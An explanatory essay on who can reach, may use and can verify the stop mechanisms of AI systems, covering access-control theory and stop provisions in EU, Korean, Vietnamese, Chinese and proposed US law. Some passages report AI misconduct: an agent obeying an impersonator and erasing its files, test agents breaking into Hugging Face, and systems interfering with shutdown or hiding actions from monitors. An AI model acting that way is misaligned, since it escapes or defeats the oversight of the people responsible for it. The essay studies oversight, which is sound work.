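# Verifying from outside who can reach an AI system's stop mechanism

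## Stop mechanisms for AI systems and the people who may need to reach them

A stop mechanism for an AI system is any means of halting the system or cutting off its use, such as revoking an account or shutting off power to a data center. Newspapers and legislators mostly call it a "kill switch". A system can have a stop mechanism that almost nobody can trigger, which matters because the people who first notice a problem may not be the people running the system. A regulator, a court, the company that rents out the servers, or someone the system is harming may need the system to stop.

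*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), starts from one of the simplest stop mechanisms, the emergency stop on an escalator, where the danger is plain to see and pressing the button takes no expertise or permission. The Boston transit authority, whose statement appears in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, tells the public that anyone can press the red button labeled STOP at the top and bottom of each escalator. The public has no comparable way to stop a hosted AI model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet. A user can close the chat window, but this ends only one conversation, and the model keeps running for everyone else. The controls that would halt the model itself are behind staff logins and data-center doors, and an outsider has no obvious way to find out whose they are.

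People who can reach a stop mechanism don't always use it, though. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, in a suburb of Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. By Perez's account, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody used the stop button, which was marked and close by. A transit worker shut the escalator down at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

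The same escalator trapped a second rider that July. This time the person ahead hit the emergency stop, and the rider injured a hand, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Between the two accidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. That may explain the different outcome, or it may just have been who was standing there; two accidents are too few to tell. A button is little use to people who don't know about it. Washington's transit authority at first left its escalator buttons unpublicized because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider.

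AI adds a further reason to hesitate, because whoever holds the switch often also bears the costs of using it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says that shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs, so a company might not use its switch even if building one was trivial.

### Four questions about a stop

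At Davis station the stop existed, everyone could reach it, everyone had permission to press it, and it worked. An AI system can fall short on any of these separately, so it helps to ask about them one at a time:

1. Does a stop mechanism exist?
2. Who can reach it? A stop is reachable for a named party if that party can bring it about within a stated time.
3. Who may use it? Permission is the legal, contractual or internal authority to trigger a stop or to order one.
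4. Does it work? A stop is effective if the system and its pending actions really halt once someone triggers it.

The time limit in the definition of reachability matters. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. An owner who needs an hour to find the right login can't reach that stop in any useful sense.

A party has direct access to a stop if it holds the credential, key or physical control that triggers it. It has access through the operator if it can get whoever runs the system to trigger the stop, by legal order or by asking. Railways have long depended on both kinds of access. A passenger can pull the alarm, but the signal has to reach the driver, and the controllers have to account for the other trains on the line. The US government went through the operator on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export-control directive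 barring foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

People with the authority to stop an AI system don't always have the access to do it, and people with access may lack authority. A judge may have the right to order a halt but no login, while a night technician at a cloud company may be able to take a machine offline in a minute without being authorized to. Some people have neither. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. Perez's framework divides the subject slightly differently. Its "technical affordances" dimension covers who is materially able to stop a system, what can be stopped and how fast. Authority is a separate dimension, and two more cover what evidence justifies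 a stop and whose knowledge counts.

A stop mechanism can also be purely legal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "legal kill switch" that lets a person or company revoke the authority of an AI agent acting on their behalf. Revocation settles the legal position of anything the agent attempts afterwards, and it doesn't depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. But the agent may keep running on a server after its authority is revoked, and someone with technical access still has to shut it down.

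Letting anybody stop an AI system, as anybody can stop an escalator, is risky because a false alarm can do harm. A needless escalator stop can injure riders, and London fines people for causing one. A false command to an agent can do more damage. In one case that Perez recounts, a stranger adopted the owner's display name and started giving an agent orders. Without checking further, the agent erased its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut down. Something therefore has to check who is giving the command, so it matters a great deal who can pass that check and how quickly.

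*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an off-switch as a mechanism that allows for the *effective* shutdown of a system, so many controls labelled "stop" might not qualify. It also gives two reasons why shutdown is hard even if the system does not resist. AI systems run in many places at once, and some do jobs, such as driving, that another system has to take over.

### The operator changes with the deployment

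The operator is the party that runs the AI system in a given deployment. An outside party is anyone else who might need to stop it, such as a regulator, a court, a cloud host, a model supplier or a person being harmed. The developer that trained the model can be either the operator or an outside party. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that once a model is in use, the developer is not in general the company serving it, and neither is the user.

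When the developer runs the model on its own servers, it is the operator, and stopping the model can be as easy as Vermeer made it sound when he told Hall, "You literally unplug a cable." When a customer installs the same model on its own servers, the customer is the operator, and the developer is an outside party with only the access that the contract and the software allow. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced, from which anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy), there may be thousands of operators, and the developer may not know who they are. Vermeer was talking about local stops. He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do", and containing a system requires knowing where it is running.

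Ansari's survey of controls on models in use covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules. Fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial production. But they are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates, and controls that work through a provider's platform are less effective when the model runs on local hardware.

The same software can run in all of these arrangements. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, offers OpenShell, its runtime for AI agents, for local, cloud, on-premises and air-gapped environments (air-gapped machines have no connection to outside networks). A developer's assurance that its system can be shut down may therefore hold for the copy in its own data center but not for one on a customer's premises.

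### Six places to halt a running agent

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps. Its two main parts are a model, which produces output, and a program, which acts on that output. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the email goes out only when the program that holds the account sends it. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it.

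A fictitious hardware wholesaler uses an agent to reorder stock. The agent is a program that runs on a machine rented from a cloud host and calls a model on a model supplier's servers. It has credentials for the wholesaler's email, ordering system and bank account. At two in the morning, it starts ordering truckloads of garden hoses. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt it: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply.

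The model supplier usually controls the model's output and the servers the model runs on, so it can block further output or stop the servers from answering requests. In either case the wholesaler's program keeps running, and an order that the model has already requested may still go through. If the supplier can't refuse requests from the wholesaler's account alone, it has to take the whole model down, which interrupts service for all its other customers.

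The operator, here the wholesaler, normally owns the interfaces to the agent's tools. It can revoke the agent's key to the ordering system, but the agent may then retry, use another tool, or send the task by a different route. This agent also has an email account from which it can write to hose manufacturers directly, so stopping it this way requires finding and revoking every key it holds.

Shutting down the program's server is more thorough, and the wholesaler and the cloud host can each do it. This ends that copy of the program, but anyone could still start the program again on another machine, and the model remains available to everyone else who calls it.

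At the processor level, below the servers, Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the usual party in control. That control is mostly over who may acquire chips, and export rules of that kind can't halt a chip already running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI safety research at Berkeley, described a proposal to Hall in which each data-center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute, and without it the system would not operate. Whoever sends the message could therefore stop the system by withholding it. NVIDIA already offers a different design. Its Sentry hardware watches agents from outside the host machine and, by the company's account in *Law at the Speed of AI*, can take milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary. This automatic stop doesn't need a person at the moment of danger, but someone still has to set the boundary beforehand.

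The last mechanism is the power supply, which a data center or a utility controls. Cutting it stops only the equipment on that supply and may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need to work out what happened.

None of the six undoes what the agent has already done. The emails have gone out and the payments have left the account, and if the manufacturers' systems process orders automatically, the trucks may be loading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that, in general, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining components depend on it or someone can interrupt them too.

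Perez doesn't claim that the list is complete, and an incident in July 2026 revealed a seventh place to intervene. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been communicating through a shared repository of software components that they were only supposed to read, and someone could have intervened by closing that channel. Perez also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI, none of which provides for a halt at several places at once.

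### Intervention owners

A list of places where an AI system can be stopped does not by itself identify the people who can stop it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) use the term "intervention owner" for the party that has technical control over a stop mechanism and can execute a shutdown order. Each level of the technology has one or more intervention owners, who need not be the system's developer.

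In the terms used above, an intervention owner is a party with direct access, though it may have no permission to decide on a stop by itself. The CSET piece mostly concerns officials who would issue an order, and it gives them practical questions to answer: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how somebody will verify that it worked. An official who knows that a cloud host could stop the wholesaler's agent, but has only the number of the host's sales department, is not much better able to get the agent stopped than the hose manufacturer is.

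The owner who answers the phone may not control the least disruptive stop. Ji and colleagues note that a network-level stop can block a single address or sever connections among many, and that an infrastructure-level stop can disconnect one chip or an entire data center. They expect that stopping an agent that has escaped its confines without its deployer's knowledge will take a combination of broader stops and more coordination among their owners. Perez is more pessimistic about that coordination, because the developer, deployer and infrastructure company can each stop part of an agentic system but none can stop all of it. Even in a single place, permissions can be split so that a stop exists but no single party can use it.

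Some of this can be negotiated in advance. The trade publication TechTarget advises chief information officers to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors before any law requires it. The table shows one possible arrangement for the wholesaler's agent at two in the morning. The wholesaler and the contracts are fictitious, and different contracts would change the entries.

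| Party | Direct access | Access through the operator | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler (operator) | Tool keys and the program's server, for the one employee on call | Is the operator | Full authority over its own agent |
| Model supplier | The model's output and the model's servers | Can ask the wholesaler to halt the program | May suspend the wholesaler's account under its terms of service |
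| Cloud host | The program's server and its power | Can ask the wholesaler to halt the program | May suspend the server for abuse, after giving notice |
| Court | None | Can order the wholesaler to stop, within days | Yes, once someone brings a case |
| Hose manufacturer receiving the orders | None | Can telephone the wholesaler from eight o'clock | None; may only ask |

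## Why seeing a switch does not show who can use it

That table was easy to fill in because the wholesaler is fictional. With a real company, an outside observer (someone who wants to know who can stop the system but has no inside access) has to rely on the company's statements and any public shutdowns.

Suppose a company invites journalists to watch an engineer shut down its AI system, and the system stops. The journalists now know that a stop mechanism exists and that this engineer could use it during the demonstration. They don't know whether the engineer could use it again the next day, since a credential can expire overnight, or whether anyone else can use it.

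A single successful attempt shows that a named party can reach the stop mechanism. Showing that nobody else can requires checking every account, key and door, and being sure that the list is complete. A rejected login doesn't prove that a person lacks access, because they may have another login that works.

### Two companies that look the same

Two fictitious companies, Alder and Birch, each run a customer-service agent. Both have publicly promised that the on-call engineer can shut the agent down within five minutes. Both have done it twice in public, taking four minutes each time. Each company also has an internal shutdown account, set up by a contractor, that can halt the agent's server. When the contract ended, Alder cancelled the contractor's login, but Birch forgot to.

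Someone can stop Birch's agent and no such person exists at Alder, but nobody can find this out by watching. Every public shutdown went through the on-call engineer's login, which works identically at the two companies. An observer who applies the same rule to each company's statements and shutdowns will therefore reach the same verdict on both, and be wrong about one of them. A hundred more shutdowns by the on-call engineers wouldn't help. The contractor could settle the matter by logging in, but the observer doesn't know the contractor exists, and the attempt might well be a crime.

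An engineer resigned from the technology company Cisco in about April 2018. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that he entered the company's cloud infrastructure that September and used his Amazon Web Services key to delete 456 virtual machines running Webex Teams, Cisco's video-meeting service. The US Department of Justice says that this shut more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. Webex Teams was not an AI agent, and deleting machines is a crude way to stop a service. Still, someone who had left the company months earlier could cut customers off, and they had no way of seeing that in advance.

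The two companies can also differ in a link that should exist. Suppose Alder and Birch have each given the regulator an emergency telephone number. Alder's rings on the on-call engineer's phone, and Birch's rings in an office no one uses. The companies' statements and public shutdowns are again identical, but this time the regulator can discover the difference by calling at two in the morning. Missing access is easier to discover than surplus access because whoever is supposed to have the access can test it. A single answered call is limited evidence, and how much repeated drills would add is a statistical question.

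### The access matrix

Computer scientists have worked on a better-defined version of this problem since the 1970s. Their basic tool is the access matrix, which Butler Lampson introduced in 1971. Its rows are subjects (users or programs that can act), and its columns are objects (anything a subject might act on, including other subjects). Each cell lists one subject's rights over one object. A "right" here is whatever the computer will let the subject do, so it corresponds to direct access, not permission.

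The relevant part of Birch's matrix looks like this:

| | Shutdown account | Agent's server |
|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | take | stop |
| Former contractor | take | |
| Shutdown account | | stop |

"Take" means that the subject can give itself any right the account has. Alder's matrix is the same, except that the contractor's row is empty.

The last column shows who currently has the stop right, and it is the same at both companies. An inspector who got an honest list of these people from each company would still miss the difference, because the contractor isn't on Birch's list but can get onto it in one step.

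Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that checking who currently holds a right is easy, because one only has to look in the relevant cell of the access matrix. The hard part is working out what the matrix could become, since people keep changing it by hiring staff, sharing files and delegating tasks.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines such changes formally. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right into a cell, deleting one, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command that lets a server's owner share the stop right would check that "own" is in the cell for that owner and server, then enter "stop" into the cell for a colleague and the same server.

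Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a given right into a cell that didn't contain it before. If no sequence can, the matrix is safe for that right. A matrix can be safe in this sense and still be undesirable, for example if the regulator can never obtain the stop right.

Sometimes it is easy to prove that someone can never gain access. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants the read right requires the giver to have it already, so nobody, including Alice, will ever be able to read the file. Checking all the commands proves this, whereas watching Alice fail to open the file for a year would not.

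### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system. They did this by showing that an access matrix can simulate any computer.

The computer in their proof is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that looks at one cell at a time. At each step the machine consults a fixed table, replaces the symbol, changes its internal state and moves the head one cell left or right. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The imitation goes as follows:

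1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes one more such right, and only the subject at the head's position has it.
3. Each line of the machine's table becomes one or more commands. A command checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them, enters the new symbol, and gives the new state to the neighboring subject. If the head moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject.
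4. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix has to go through the machine's calculation step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine gets there.

An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore predict whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Showing that someone can obtain a right is easier than showing that they can't. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) explains that the problem is semi-decidable, and that practical tools exploit this by searching for a sequence of commands that produces the right. If such a sequence exists, an exhaustive search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search may never end, and the person running it can't tell whether to keep waiting. The journalists at the shutdown had the same trouble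 on a small scale, since one example could prove that someone had access but no number of examples could prove that someone didn't.

The 1976 theorem concerns whether a right can appear anywhere in the matrix. For a stop mechanism, the more useful question is whether a particular person, such as a former contractor, can ever get the stop right over a particular server. Tripunitara and Li proved that this narrower question is also undecidable, which earlier authors had asserted without proof. They also objected to the original definition of a leak, which includes cases where a person loses a right and later regains it. Under that definition, a system is unsafe if an engineer hands in the shutdown key after each shift and collects it the next morning. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare later matrices with the starting one.

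### Cases that can be decided

The imitation works only if the commands can keep creating new subjects. Without create commands, there are finitely many possible matrices, and a computer could in principle check them all. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem is complete for polynomial space, so the running time probably grows exponentially and the check may still be infeasible in practice.

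Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for finding leaks in systems where every command performs a single operation. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method is very unlikely. Their proof contained an error, which Tripunitara and Li repaired. If such a system is unsafe, a short list of commands that leads to the leak always proves it, although finding that list may be hard. There is probably no guarantee of a short proof that a safe system is safe. Harrison and colleagues admitted that these systems were "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.

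A newer result concerns NGAC, an access-control standard published by the American National Standards Institute. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) assumes a finite set of possible users and resources and one operation per command. Safety is then decidable but coNP-complete, which again means that any leak has a short proof, but there is probably no guarantee of a short proof that no leak exists. The running time of the paper's algorithm grows roughly as 1.45<sup>n</sup> in the worst case, compared with 2<sup>n</sup> for brute force, where n is the number of possible links that the rules might have to keep apart. For a hundred links, that is about 10<sup>16</sup> instead of 10<sup>30</sup>.

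Ordinary precautions can push the algorithm close to its worst case. Tan and colleagues give the example of a rule that whoever prepares paychecks may not also authorize them. A company might well want a similar rule for its stop mechanism, so that no single employee can take down a service by mistake or out of spite. Many such rules could make it harder to work out who can stop what.

The take-grant model avoids much of this difficulty by using a fixed set of commands. Lipton and Snyder published the central analysis in 1977, and *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the four rules. The model represents a system as a graph. Its points are subjects and objects, of which only subjects can act, and an arrow from x to y shows the rights that x has over y.

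- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over a third point.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over a third point.
- **Create:** x can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can delete its own rights over y.

If everybody cooperates, two subjects joined by a take or grant arrow can pass rights in both directions, whichever way the arrow points. So in a group of subjects joined by such arrows, which Snyder calls an island, each can obtain any right that another has. Rights can also cross from one island to another along certain chains of passive objects, called bridges. The safety question is then whether a suitable route connects the person to the right. Bishop stresses in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that this test is fast, taking time proportional to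 the size of the graph even though the rules allow unlimited new accounts.

At Birch, the former contractor has a take arrow to the shutdown account, and the account has a stop arrow to the server, so one use of the take rule gives the contractor the stop right. At Alder, no arrow leads to or from the contractor, so no sequence of the four rules can give the contractor that right. Snyder also worked out when someone can obtain a right without its holders granting it, which he calls theft, and how many people must act for this to happen (one, at Birch).

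### What the theorem means for a real company

In 1976, Harrison and colleagues ruled out a single method for deciding safety in all systems, but they cautioned that a particular system might still be proved safe. It may therefore be possible to know who can stop a given company's AI. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable wherever owners decide who gets access to their things. For one of the earliest such schemes, they give an algorithm that decides safety in time proportional to the cube of the input size.

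A real company has a finite number of accounts and keys. If its policy is fixed, so that nobody can add accounts or pass on rights, the matrix never changes and reading it answers the safety question. If people can change the matrix, but only by fixed rules and up to some maximum number of accounts, the question can still be answered in principle, and the answer may be quick to find if the rules are simple. Automated analysis of cloud access policies is already in commercial use. The theorem still means that no vendor can sell a tool that certifies every conceivable access system. A company that lets its staff delegate rights under complicated conditions may also have trouble answering the question about itself.

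So I wouldn't blame undecidability for the outside observer's predicament.

The observer's problem is that they don't have the matrix. A laptop could tell Alder from Birch in a fraction of a second given the two graphs, but both graphs are inside the companies, where the observer can't see them.

Even an insider with the full matrix has to make assumptions. An administrator can usually give the stop right to anybody, so almost every system is unsafe unless the analysis assumes that administrators won't. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting such trusted people from the matrix before the test. Li and Tripunitara consider this a mistake, because other people can still gain access through a trusted person's account. They keep trusted people in the matrix and assume only that those people don't initiate changes. So when a company says that nobody else can stop its system, it usually means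 that nobody else can as long as certain administrators don't change who has access, and an outsider would want to know which administrators those are.

The matrix may also differ from the real system. Bishop uses "safe" for abstract models and "secure" for real systems, and a system is secure only if it also implements the model correctly, which is much harder to prove. Information can also spread without any change in rights, as when someone shows a document to a colleague who isn't allowed to open it. If the document contains the password to the shutdown account, one more person can stop the agent, but the matrix hasn't changed.

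### Permission is harder to see than access

An inspector with enough inside access can at least test a login, but permission depends on contracts, job descriptions and statutes. A shutdown doesn't reveal permission, because the machine halts the same way whether or not the person was allowed to stop it. Perez draws a related distinction between a switch, which is a technical artifact, and stopping, which is a legal and institutional practice.

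Statutes are public, but most contracts and job descriptions aren't, and all three may conflict with each other or with what people do. A night engineer's job description may allow her to halt anything in an emergency, while everyone on her team knows she is supposed to call the director first. An outsider who obtained all the paperwork could still be wrong about what she would feel free to do.

A very public stop can reveal little about who is permitted to order one. An export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, but according to Perez, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders can't check what authority the government relied on.

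An observer also cannot assume that the people who can reach a switch are the people permitted to use it. The former Cisco engineer had access but no permission. A regulator with a statutory power to halt Birch's agent has permission, but cannot reach the switch if all it has is the telephone number of the empty office.

### Is it enough to know that the stop works?

One might object that outsiders don't need to know who can stop an AI system, as long as the stop works and a competent company runs the system. People ride in elevators without knowing who can cut the power. And a list of who has the keys would mostly help people who want to steal them.

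Outsiders worry most about who can stop the system when the operator is asleep, isn't the first to notice the problem, or doesn't want to stop, perhaps because stopping would lose it money. Otherwise, it hardly matters to anyone else which employee does it. A working stop is also a hazard if the wrong person can use it, as it was for Cisco's customers.

Perez's study of AI incidents gives some idea of how often a working stop would have been enough. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. They found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, Perez found that the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to stop the system. For physical harms and agentic systems,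 it was mostly the technical capacity.

The split is only a rough guide, because it depends on uncertain judgments about what somebody could have done. If it is even roughly right, showing that the stop worked would have missed the main problem in many of the informational, economic and societal cases. The objection is stronger for agents, where the stop itself was more often what was missing and a working one would be real progress.

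The objection is also right that outsiders don't need names. A hospital that books its appointments through Birch's agent doesn't need to know who the on-call engineer is. It would want to know which parties can stop the agent, how long each of them needs, and whether anyone can stop it who shouldn't be able to. Birch could publish most of that now. But it couldn't warn the hospital about the contractor, because it has forgotten that the contractor's login still works.

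## What laws and bills say about who may order a stop

Statutes are public, so an outsider can at least begin to research who may order a stop by reading them. Perez searched forty documents for provisions on stopping AI. He included laws, international agreements and other instruments written mainly to govern AI, along with related technical standards and company policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid an output, such as deepfake bans. He thinks the list is probably incomplete even by these criteria.

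Seven of the forty laws and bills contain a binding stop requirement, meaning that they let a public authority order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require someone to build in the ability to halt. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. California's requirement is the least like a stop, because it cuts off a single licensee while the system keeps running for everyone else. The provider must revoke the license within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer attach the required provenance disclosure to its output.

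"Seven of forty" is a little unfair to lawmakers. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, all written for the same problem, and five are company policies or voluntary commitments, which nobody expects to bind. Counting the chatbot statutes as one and leaving out those five documents gives seven of twenty-three. More important here, only three of the instruments target a system in operation, however one counts: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean acts.

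The table sets out the main provisions outside the United States, as Perez describes them.

| Provision | Who decides | Who carries out the stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 14(4)(e) | The deployer's assigned overseer | The same overseer | When the overseer sees a need |
| EU AI Act, art. 26(5) | The deployer | The deployer, for its own use | On reason to think the system presents a risk |
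| EU AI Act, arts. 79–83 | The national market surveillance authority | The company responsible | After finding a breach or a risk |
| EU AI Act, art. 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | At the Commission's discretion |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act, art. 60(3) | The head of any central administrative agency | The developer, user or service provider | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
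| Korea, AI Framework Act, art. 40(3) | The Minister of Science and ICT | The company in breach | After an investigation finds a violation |
| Vietnam, AI law, art. 12 | The developer or provider, or the competent state agency | The developer or provider | On a serious incident |
| China, 2023 generative AI measures, art. 21 | The relevant regulators | The service provider | If it refuses to correct a fault, or in serious cases |
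| China, 2026 human-like AI measures, arts. 24 and 30 | The provider, or the relevant regulators | The provider | On a major security threat, or if it refuses to correct a fault |

In every row, officials may order a stop, but the company that supplies or uses the system carries it out. None of these provisions gives officials direct access to the stop mechanism.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires a stop mechanism. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a high-risk system (broadly, the company that puts it on the market under its own name) to build it so that human overseers can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The company using the system (the "deployer") assigns the overseers. No public authority may press the button or use the article to order someone else to press it.

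Under article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk. The provider writes those instructions, and the deployer gets no independent way to discover what they leave out. The duty covers only the deployer's own use, so a hospital that suspends a faulty system has no say in whether another hospital keeps using it.

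Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The public powers in articles 79 to 83 come from product-safety law and mainly concern what may be on the market. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. The wholesaler's agent could keep placing orders during those three weeks. If the company doesn't act, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and article 83 covers formal failings such as a missing CE mark. These powers apply to a running system only because the Act's definition of "recall" includes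 disabling its use.

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act can also place the duty to stop a system on a company that lacks the ability to do so. A company that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider. The company that trained the underlying model, and may still be running it, must then give the new provider information and "reasonably expected technical access", but the Act intends this help for certifying the system, not halting it. An observer who looked up the legal provider could therefore find a company that can stop the system only by asking its supplier to do so.

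During an incident, the Act mostly requires the parties to notify each other. The deployer tells the provider and the authority, and the provider tells its distributors and customers. Perez notes that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Someone the system is harming may complain to the market surveillance authority, which only has to take the complaint into account.

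### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's article 60(3), which dates from 2020, looks like the strongest emergency power of the group. The head of any central administrative agency may ask a developer, user or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency head may make this request whether or not the company has broken a rule, and whatever the company thinks of the danger.

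However, another paragraph of the same article only lets the Minister of Science and ICT recommend that companies adopt an emergency shutdown. Korean officials can therefore demand that a company use a mechanism it never had to install, and a company without one might well argue that it has good cause not to comply. The article also does not specify which agency acts, or whether it should approach the developer, the provider or the user. Perez doubts that a power this dispersed could work in an actual emergency. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, did little to fix this. It lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation, and it funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

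Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system between companies and the state more clearly than any other national instrument that Perez read. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The competent state agency can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, whether or not the company has failed to act. A transitional rule lets the state authority demand the suspension of systems that were already running when the law took effect if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

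The Chinese measures mainly control information. The 2023 rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, and let regulators suspend the service if the provider won't make corrections or the case is serious. Rules on human-like AI companions, in effect since July 2026, also require providers to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the records. Those records would help anyone who has to reconstruct a stop afterwards, and Perez found no other instrument in force with a comparable record-keeping duty. Chinese regulators act under five separate statutes and usually suspend a service only after warnings, public criticism and an order to correct.

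### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. When the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls. Some states have incident-reporting laws, but those laws don't let the officials who receive a report halt anything.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal under which officials could order a halt to an AI system that is already running. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports Lieu's argument that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions and cyberattacks. He wants the federal government to have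 "the clear authority and process" to shut down systems that go rogue. By early October, the bill was with the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the targets as developers, but the definition covers only companies that operate and offer the system, so a developer that only publishes its weights may fall outside it. Lieu has said that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models,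 according to an article on his office's website.

Within 90 days of the bill's enactment, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to stop the model from producing output, terminate users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving dependent operations to a backup, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

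The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary acts through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's text requires an incident before any order, although the sponsors' press release describes stopping a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds preventive. Unintended conduct counts as an incident if it kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, but an incident need not be a disaster. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, as does a system concealing its actions from a monitor.

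The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test when they got out, and a company in that position could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The department could reply that breaking into another company's computers is not part of any test. The bill doesn't settle the point, so the agents would be running while lawyers argued about it.

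A company that receives an order must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what the system did), notify users where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. There is no deadline in hours. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order.

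Once the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The department must also report to Congress on the incident, the measures it ordered and the company concerned, but the report doesn't have to include the result of the audit.

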